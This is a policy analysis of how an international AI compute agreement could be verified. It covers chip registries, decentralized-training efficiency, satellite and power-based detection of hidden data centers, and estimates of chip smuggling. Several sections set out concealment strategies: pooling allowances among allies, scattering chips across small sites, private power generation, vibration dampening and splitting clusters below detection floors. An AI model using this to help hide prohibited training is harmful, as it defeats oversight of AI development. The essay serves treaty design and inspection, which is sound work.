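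MIRI's definition already counts chips by network as well as by location, so the difficulty is checking the connections. Internet providers could report heavy traffic between sites with AI chips, but they would need to know where those sites were, and their customers would have good reason to object. Aguirre describes a less intrusive method in which each chip carries a built-in list of the chips it may connect to. This would cap the size of a cluster without anyone reading its traffic. However, users would need permission to rearrange or resell their own equipment, and the method wouldn't help with older chips that can't enforce such a list.

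Inspectors could learn the size of the exempt stock from a registry of every chip. Belfield proposes starting with the most advanced chips. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and inspectors would later add random audits to check that chips were at their recorded locations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Governments could use its data to refuse licenses to exporters with suspicious records. They point out that someone first has to define a high-performance AI chip. That definition largely determines how many ordinary people the registry affects.

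*If Anyone Builds It* considers registering all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent but doesn't require it, for the same reasons MIRI expects few loose chips. This seems too relaxed. An H100 costs about as much as a car, and most countries register cars without much complaint. A registry of data-center chips would be a small burden on buyers already making a large purchase. A registry that also included gaming processors would be far more intrusive, because it would list millions of private homes.

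Even the narrower registry would be sensitive. Rivals could use it to learn which laboratories were well equipped, and thieves could use it to find expensive hardware. National authorities could keep the names and addresses and give international inspectors only totals, along with a random sample of entries to check. That would protect owners from foreign governments better than from their own. Aguirre also suggests that chips could prove their location by answering signed messages. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the sender. This can show that a chip hasn't left a small country, without revealing the exact building, but it can't show whether that building holds 16 chips or 1,600.

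With a registry, a government could enforce a national cap on exempt chips. If the cap were 5,000 H100-equivalents, the country could have about 312 exempt sites at the per-site limit. After that, a new laboratory would have to use chips in a monitored data center or wait for someone else to give up an allowance. MIRI doesn't consider remote use very onerous, since many companies already rent computing power this way. But a hospital may want its own servers to protect patient records, and a company may want them to protect trade secrets. To use a monitored data center, they would have to trust its operator and the inspectors. Allowances might also become so valuable that large firms would buy up most of them.

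The cap is the only one of these measures that limits the total directly, but nobody can check it without a registry. Counting by owner also depends on knowing who has bought which chips. It is therefore best to start with a point-of-sale registry of data-center chips and set the cap once inspectors know how many exempt chips there are. This would leave gaming processors uncounted. About 390 of them match 130 H100s, so a strict ban on runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would still have a gap that only much more intrusive rules could close.

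### Dividing the tolerance among states

A cap on exempt chips in each country does not cap the world total, for much the same reason that a limit on each site does not. If negotiators decide that the world can tolerate 10,000 unaccounted-for H100-equivalents and then allow each of twenty states that many, they have accepted a total of 200,000.

A single worldwide tolerance would match the risk most closely, because a training run takes the same number of chips wherever they are. But no government would be responsible for keeping within it. If 12,000 chips were missing worldwide, each government could say that the excess was in another country, and inspectors wouldn't know whom to question. States outside the agreement would be an even larger problem. A nonmember with 1 percent of the world's stock would have 200,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, twenty times the tolerance, so a worldwide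 tolerance makes sense only if nearly every state with many chips has joined.

Negotiators could divide the world figure of 10,000 chips into national shares, but every formula would clearly disadvantage some country. Equal shares among 190 states would allow each one 52 chips. The United States couldn't account for its chips that precisely, and many small states wouldn't need the allowance. Shares in proportion to each country's chips would suit the inspectors, since larger inventories have larger errors. Based on shipments since 2022, the United States would get about 7,200, China about 1,000, and all other countries 1,800 between them. China would hardly agree to let its rival lose track of seven times as many chips. Equal shares for the two great powers are easier to imagine, even though the American inventory would then have to be much more accurate than China's.

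Several states could also pool the chips that each may leave unaccounted for. They wouldn't need to ship the chips to one country or link them over a network. One state could train a model on its hidden chips for 90 days, then send the file to a partner, which would continue the run on its own. Two states with 6,500 chips each could complete 10²⁶ FLOP this way in 180 days, and each would need to run its chips for only 90 days.

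To prevent this, negotiators would have to divide the dangerous quantity by the number of states that might plausibly work together. The table shows the results for a dangerous quantity of 13,000 H100-equivalents, assuming an American stock of 14 million, or 72 percent of the 2025 baseline, and a Chinese stock of 1.12 million.

| States that might pool their chips | Each state's allowance must stay below | As a share of the American stock | As a share of the Chinese stock |
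|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6,500 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2,600 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 650 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The allowances quickly become so small that an inventory of millions of chips is unlikely to be accurate enough to enforce them. Planning for twenty conspirators is probably unnecessary, though, because twenty governments would find it hard to keep a secret, and the United States and China are unlikely to work together on a project that each would most want to use against the other. A conspiracy of two or three close allies is more realistic.

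This is a reason to set a tolerance for each alliance as well as each state. Suppose each state may have up to 6,500 unaccounted H100-equivalents, but an alliance may have no more than 10,000 in total. Two allies that each used their full allowance would then trigger an investigation, even though neither had exceeded its own limit. But careless bookkeeping by one member would use up the others' allowance. Alliances also change, many states belong to none, and a government could be offended at being counted with a neighbor. States with few chips might object less to being grouped by the regional coalitions that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for coordinating inspections, such as one among Southeast Asian countries.

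Trade between members needs its own rule under any of these arrangements. Scher and colleagues would approve chip sales within and between member states by default, but track them. *Article VI*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that a sale has a fairly short-term effect because chips typically last only a few years, whereas chipmaking equipment could add to a country's capacity for much longer. That reasoning works for declared sales, but a few years is long enough for a prohibited run. If an exporter removes 5,000 chips from its inventory and the importer never adds them, both national accounts may appear to balance, and each government can blame the other. Inspectors would have to match every export with an import, and could count any unmatched shipment against both countries' allowances until someone found the chips.

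## How well scattered chips can train together

Sixteen thousand chips spread across a thousand small sites can't train a model as fast as the same chips in one building. If the slowdown makes scattered chips nearly useless for training, inspectors can concentrate on large sites. But if the chips still train at half speed, a thousand exempt laboratories with 16 chips each are as useful to a violator as a secret data center with 8,000 chips.

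### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a copy of it and a different batch of data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would make the model fit its batch better. The groups then average their gradients, use the average to update every copy, and start the next step. No group can continue until the slowest one has sent its gradient.

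A gradient has one number for every parameter, so at each step the groups exchange about as much data as the model contains. Connections within data centers are fast enough for this. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and machines in the same data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) calculates that if a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, were trained over links that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about 8 days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

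### Exchanging less data

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it contacts the others. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. DiLoCo's developers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Performance falls because the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is a less useful update than one the sites had worked out together. The loss grows with the number of sites.

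Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at ordinary precision, a 146-fold reduction. The sites also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so each one sent more than 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training. They stored most of what they hadn't sent and added it to the next round, so small but consistent changes eventually got through.

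Another approach is to split the model itself, so that each site holds only a few layers. Machines with little memory can then help train a large model. But the sites have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, so this works over the internet only with heavy compression. Avraham and colleagues compressed these results about 100-fold.

### The record so far

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Taking part at one time | Comparison with ordinary training |
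|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 sites | Chips computed 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 sites | Chips computed 94.5% of the time, with test scores close to those of similar models |
| Google DeepMind's test (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | 4 regions | Average test score of 64.1%, against 64.4% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | About 100 machines | 63% as efficient |

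Covenant-72B was the largest published training run of the DiLoCo type as of May 2026. Its sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data, over connections no faster than a good home internet connection. The resulting model averaged 69.6 percent on seven standard tests. K2, a model of similar size trained in an ordinary cluster with slightly more compute, averaged 69.3 percent, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, with nearly twice the compute, averaged 71.3 percent.

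These scores show that the method works at this scale, but they don't measure how much efficiency is lost by scattering the chips. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their data and training recipes, and good data can hide a loss in efficiency. Not every run has gone well. A version of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience model scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give on a test with four possible answers to each question.

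*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) provides a better comparison, because Google DeepMind tested its low-communication method against conventional training. The results differed by a negligible 0.3 percentage points. However, Google used a few large data centers in four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are faster than most small laboratories have, but well below the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft from Scher and colleagues treats separate groups of chips as one cluster.

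Pluralis-8B's training more closely resembled the case of many small caches. Pluralis Research ran 44 of its own machines and let about 60 outside machines take part at a time, most of them with consumer graphics processors. Over 40 days, outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much training data as a group of H100s in a data center would have. The model's training loss stayed close to that of an ordinary run, so this slower processing accounts for most of the efficiency lost by scattering the chips. But the run was small, with less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

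Training across scattered chips is already a concern for an agreement as strict as Scher and colleagues' draft. Covenant-72B used almost half the compute at which the draft would ban new training, and nearly five times its limit for post-training. Each site had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or roughly 16 to 24 H100-equivalents, so the smallest sites were about the size that the draft exempts. The project recruited participants openly and rewarded them. A secret project would be harder to organize, but it would use the same training method.

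In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Sevilla doubts that they will keep up this pace, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, he estimates that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

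That limit matters little for a state with a hidden stock, since it already has its chips. But Sevilla's technical analysis still applies. He thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, and that bandwidth won't be the obstacle anytime soon.

### An efficiency factor for scattered chips

An efficiency factor e, between 0 and 1, can represent the loss from scattering chips. N scattered chips do as much useful training as e × N chips at one site, so a violator who would need N chips at one site needs N / e scattered chips.

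Published experiments give a value for small numbers of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so e is about 0.67. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then for s sites

e = s^(−0.195)

At 10,000 sites this gives about 0.17, which matches Sevilla's estimate that such a run would take six times the compute. He calls the extrapolation naive, and it may overstate the compute needed for large models, because their copies drift apart less.

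The strictest case in the earlier calculations is a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. It takes 130 H100s, or nine exempt sites with 16 chips each, if training across sites loses no efficiency. By this formula, e is 0.65 for nine sites, so their 144 chips are equivalent to 94 and the run takes about 125 days. To finish in 90 days, the violator would need 14 sites.

### MIRI's simulator

Researchers have no measurements of training across hundreds of sites, so MIRI built a simulator. MIRI announced the results in April 2026 in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, and the full report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), followed in May. Robi Rahman assumed that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

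The simulator multiplies several losses together. Training for many steps between exchanges loses 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates loses about 1 percent. The largest loss comes from averaging copies that have learned from different data, which leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the value, depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. If the model is split across sites, compressing the intermediate results adds a further loss.

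Rahman let the runs last up to 740 days. He calculated this limit with Sevilla and colleagues' formula for the longest worthwhile training run, assuming that an agreement had slowed progress to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for budgets. At today's rates of progress, the same formula gives four and a half months.

| Training compute reached | Sites | Efficiency factor e | Hardware cost |
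|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | About 0.03 | $3.8 billion |

For the last row, Rahman gives an efficiency of 0.39, but that figure covers only the operations the chips perform. The 4,706 sites have about 75,000 H100s. At the pace of the chips in the smaller runs, these would perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, but the simulator's figure is 10²⁶. The factor that matters for counting chips is therefore about 0.03. In this run each copy of the model is split between two sites, so the chips presumably spend most of their time waiting for data.

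Rahman applies a separate penalty for model quality. A small site can't hold a very large model, so a violator has to train a smaller one on more data than is ideal. In the 34-site run, this makes 10²⁵ FLOP worth only 6.4 × 10²⁴. Leaving this penalty out of e is reasonable for moderate runs, because developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. The penalty is harder to ignore at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the simulated model is only as good as one an ordinary cluster could train with a fifth of the compute.

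The simulator is most reliable for the first few rows. Rahman fitted its main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B showed that sites could compress their updates almost ten times as much as the simulator had assumed, so Rahman changed that setting. But it had at most 20 sites, so it couldn't test the loss from averaging hundreds of copies, which dominates the results for larger networks. Rahman thinks most of his extrapolations underestimate what a violator could do, though he also assumes, in the violator's favor, that it has unlimited good data and can keep going for two years.

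The table below applies different values of e to the earlier example of a thousand laboratories with 16 H100s each. As before, the chips run at half of peak speed when they aren't waiting.

| Basis for e | e | Equivalent chips in one place | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 | 16,000 | 18 hours | 73 days |
| Pluralis-8B, about 100 machines | 0.63 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
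| Trend from 1 to 8 sites, extended to 1,000 | 0.26 | 4,200 | 3 days | 9 months |
| Simulator, 625 sites | 0.15 | 2,400 | 5 days | 16 months |
| Simulator, 4,706 sites | 0.03 | 480 | 24 days | 6.7 years |

These laboratories could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before someone noticed at the highest plausible values of e, but not at the lowest. The uncertainty about e makes no practical difference to a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the laboratories would reach that limit in less than a month even at the lowest value.

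### The memory amendment

MIRI added the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory because of this research. If the draft limited only speed, a violator could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and fit a large model on them. This would avoid much of the loss from splitting the model or training one that is too small. The memory limit reduces the largest model that fits at an exempt site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

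In April, MIRI estimated that the amendment would nearly double the cost of training and require five times as many sites. The full report gives the same figure for sites, but for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP it finds that the cost rises by only about 50 percent, from $31 million to $46 million. A state would hardly notice that difference. Going from 34 sites to about 170 is a bigger problem, because the state has to manage and protect every one of them. The amendment also places little burden on honest owners, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory.

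However, it does nothing about the smallest violation. The simulated run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires only two sites with 16 H100s each, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory.

### Work that loses little from dispersal

These losses all apply to pretraining, which needs the most communication. Inference needs almost none, because each copy of a model can work by itself. The 1,280 gigabytes at an exempt site can hold a model with about 600 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or twice as many at 8 bits, before allowing for working memory. For any model that fits, e is close to 1. Running on 10,000 scattered chips instead of 10,000 chips in a data center would hardly reduce the number of AI agents, which matters if the danger is thousands of agents doing research. The agents could also run small experiments at single sites, and only large training runs would lose efficiency.

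Reinforcement learning falls in between. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model to favor the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate sites can generate independently, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used more than 800 machines to train its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

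With that split, four fifths of the work has an e of about 1. If the remaining fifth has an e of 0.4, the whole run takes 0.8 + 0.2 / 0.4 = 1.3 times as much compute as it would in one place, so the overall e is 0.77. A violator who did all the updating at one site would lose even less efficiency. The sites still have to download new versions of the model, so very large models would lose more. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes almost an hour and a half to download, and one with 600 billion parameters takes more than a day. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

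If an agreement's tolerance for unaccounted compute is based on post-training or automated research, it should therefore count scattered chips at or near full value. A discount makes sense only if the agreement is mainly meant to limit large pretraining runs, and even then it should be modest when the chips are spread across only a few sites.

### The exposure that comes with many sites

The main argument against worrying about scattered chips is that a violator couldn't keep the sites secret. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one for setup and maintenance, and thinks no one could guarantee that none of them would talk. The violator would also have to buy the hardware, and would need more of it the lower e is. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the governance problems these methods create, similarly stresses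 that export controls remain relevant.

The strength of this argument depends on the number of sites. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance of revealing the project during the run, independently of the others. A project with two sites would have a 98 percent chance of staying secret. That chance falls to 71 percent with 34 sites, 18 percent with 170, and about 0.2 percent with 625. The 1 percent is invented, but for any constant risk per site, the chance of staying secret falls exponentially as the number of sites grows.

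MIRI's figure of tens of thousands of sites is higher than any in its own simulations of these runs. The full report gives a figure of hundreds or thousands, and the simulated two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 4,706. The argument about exposure is convincing at that scale. It is much weaker for 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 34 sites or perhaps 170, and it hardly applies to 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes two. Post-training and inference can also start with a handful of sites. The risk of exposure therefore does the least to support a strict ban, because such a ban prohibits even small runs.

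The risk per site also depends on who the violator is. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, because an informant inside a government project has much more to fear and a foreign reward program can't easily reach them. Buying $441 million of chips would draw attention to a private company in a market economy, but a government that acquired its chips before the agreement wouldn't need to buy any.

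On the other hand, the risks to sites that work together aren't independent. Evidence from one can lead inspectors to the rest, so a project with 34 sites may be more fragile than the calculation suggests. Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across a suspected network, because training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost. He is less hopeful about controlling internet connections. Slower links would make scattered training much more expensive, but ordinary household connections are already fast enough, so a government would have to slow everyone's internet to stop it.

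## How small a hidden stock can be found

A tolerance of 130 missing chips gives no assurance if a violator could hide 10,000 with little risk of discovery. Negotiators therefore have to compare any tolerance they favor with the detection floor, which is the size below which known methods can't reliably find a hidden facility.

The main public estimate of how small a hidden stock can be found comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who asked at what size each search method fails. They conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owners weren't trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undiscovered if their owners were hiding them.

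### Heat, power and satellite images

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and cooling equipment is the main visible difference between a data center and a warehouse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this difference is harder to see at smaller data centers, as the table summarizes. The last column comes from a 2023 industry survey they cite, which probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites.

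| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else such equipment is common | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

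Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of tall cooling towers beside such a small building is a strong clue that it houses AI chips. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container that looks like any other air-conditioned container.

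The evidence for a floor at 10 MW comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four sites are too few to settle the matter, since a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real floor for this method could be anywhere in that range, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

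Finding a data center in a large country is also harder than recognizing one in an image, because someone first has to choose the right image. Epoch AI expects to miss some that are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases. It also says the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 10 MW figure may therefore be optimistic for a nationwide search, even if nobody is trying to hide the sites.

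Electricity records can narrow the search. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size that the customer was running AI. A 0.1 MW load looks ordinary, since millions of American businesses each have a similar one.

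Inspectors could instead visit every known data center. If 280 inspectors, as many as the IAEA had in 2021, each checked one site a week, they would visit 10,000 to 30,000 sites in eight months to two years. That would catch an owner who had misdescribed a data center, but not one who had put the chips in a building that nobody listed as a data center.

### Deliberate concealment

A violator can remove many of these clues. It can generate its own electricity, so no utility records the load. Koopmanschap and Barten note that private generation may become normal for data centers, which would make it less suspicious. A state can also close its airspace to foreign drones and aircraft, though not to satellites. Eavesdropping on internet traffic helps little when the chips are in one building, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside.

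Underground sites are harder to see, but seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from their compressors and fans unless the owner has dampened them. The sensors have to be nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

Removing every clue at once is harder than removing one. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power, and a private power plant needs fuel and gives off heat. Suppose satellite images, power records and informants each have an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a site. Together they would expose it 78 percent of the time. But a competent violator would try to defeat all three, so their failures may not be independent.

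Koopmanschap and Barten consider a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal. But the upper end of their range is a judgment rather than a test result, and they say concealment needs much more study.

Newer chips may also increase the smallest amount of compute that analysts can find, because analysts detect sites by their heat and power use, not their computing speed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents at 395 MW for late 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with 8,400 now. If analysts still couldn't recognize sites below 10 MW, a violator could hide almost three times as much compute at each one. This is a concern mainly if an agreement starts late or fails to keep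 new chips from violators, since older hidden chips don't become more efficient.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Sales records have an advantage over satellites because every chip has a buyer, no matter how small the building that houses it. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of the world's stock, 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, to named companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. At half of peak speed, a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, so the bound is too high to give assurance under any of the proposed limits.

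The 78 percent figure also comes from estimates of market share, not from tracking individual chips. Epoch AI uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports to divide chipmakers' total sales among companies. It counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, not the AI developer that uses it, and it doesn't record which country the chip is in.

An inspectorate would need serial numbers and delivery records to turn these estimates into an inventory. Even then, the inventory could be wrong if a buyer had secretly passed the chips on.

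### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling into China is a large real-world example of authorities losing track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute.

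Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 cover the alleged diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25 percent of all diversion had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

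Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. A Supermicro cofounder arrested in March 2026 has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and the company is not named in the case. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference amounts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China. This gap at a single importer is almost as large as the 130,000 H100s that could reach the most permissive training limits in 90 days.

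The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might have sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two methods gave similar results, but the final interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from both methods, which narrows the interval most when their errors are unrelated. But both methods depend on what journalists and investigators managed to see, and some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Its agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because its analyst started from a think tank's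 figures that also inspired part of Epoch AI's model.

Work published in late 2026 added detail but didn't settle the total amount smuggled. In *Should We Track AI Chips* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that the known cases set only a minimum, and that the total depends heavily on whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling remains hidden. If the allegations, which cover 282,000 H100-equivalents, captured all but the hidden share, the total would be 564,000 at 50 percent hidden and 2.8 million at 90 percent. The interview also cites an estimate, without naming its source, of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This may be Epoch AI's estimate, which is 466,000 chips.

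C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual transactions. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, bundled into much larger contracts (C4ADS, 2026). The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a facial-recognition server for one university alongside a project to build a smart classroom. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At 2025 prices for an H100 or H200, $13.4 million would buy roughly 450 to 600 chips.

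These documented purchases are around a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume. Even purchases this small matter under a strict ban. If the diverted shipments contained 450 H100s and someone brought them together, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 days. An investigator would have to look for them in contracts for classrooms and other ordinary projects.

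Smuggling figures don't directly predict how many chips would stay hidden under an agreement. The smugglers were evading American officials, and the Chinese government had no duty to help find the chips. If China joined an agreement, its government could question sellers who now operate fairly openly, then declare most of the chips they had sold. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are also spread among many buyers rather than held in one secret cluster.

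But the United States would have trouble checking the Chinese declaration. Suppose the true number is 660,000 and China declares 400,000. The declared figure is well within Epoch AI's interval, so American analysts couldn't use the smuggling evidence to show that it was false. China would have 260,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, twice as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. An honest government whose officials had missed 260,000 chips would submit the same declaration.

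### The limits that inspectors could check

The table compares the proposed limits with the detection floor. The training figures assume that the chips are in one place and run at half their peak speed. The speed limits use the approximate H100 conversion from Aguirre's proposal. The last column applies Koopmanschap and Barten's findings to a single facility.

| Limit | H100s needed if they stay hidden for 90 days | If they stay hidden for 2 years | Could inspectors find a site that size? |
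|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 13 | 2 | No |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 130 | 16 | No |
| Training above 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 1,300 | 160 | Unlikely |
| Speed above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (Miotti and colleagues) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| Speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (Aguirre) | 100,000 | 100,000 | Probably, even if the owner hides it |
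| Training above 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 130,000 | 16,000 | Probably at 130,000, but not at 16,000 if the owner hides it |

The two strictest proposals need a tolerance that current methods can't check. For a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the detection floor for an unconcealed site is 77 times the dangerous quantity, and the largest concealed site in Koopmanschap and Barten's range is about 770 times that quantity. Even if better analysis lowered the floor to 3,000 H100-equivalents, an undetected site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four days. Hardware for post-training is even harder to detect, because the 13 H100s required fit in two servers.

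The 10²⁷ FLOP limit looks enforceable if other states can find and stop a run within 90 days. If they need two years, a violator could reach the limit with 16,000 H100s, and a hidden site of that size might go undetected. A violator could also split 130,000 chips among 13 sites of 10,000 each so that no site was much larger than the floor, though training would be less efficient.

Better algorithms would also soon eliminate the margin. If inspectors can find concealed sites only above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the dangerous quantity would fall from 130,000 to below what inspectors can detect in about three months. If they could find sites as small as 10,000, this would take 2.3 years. For the permissive proposals, learning how well a state can conceal a large data center would therefore be more useful than measuring chip speeds more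 precisely.

### How inspectors could lower the floor

These comparisons are based on what researchers can do with public information, but an agreement would give inspectors much more. Full tracking of new chips would probably be the most valuable addition, and the narrow supply chain makes it feasible even under low limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking succeeds, inspectors need to search only for chips that went unaccounted for before the agreement began. Thieves might still steal small numbers of new chips in transit. A secret factory for advanced chips isn't feasible today, and even a smaller one in the future would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

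If no new chips entered the hidden stock, inspectors could keep searching for the same sites. With a 30 percent chance of finding a given site each year, they would have an 83 percent chance of finding it within five years, but about an 8 percent chance within the first 90 days. Repeated searches would therefore help greatly against a project that needed years, such as a long run on a small cluster, but would do little to stop a short run before it finished.

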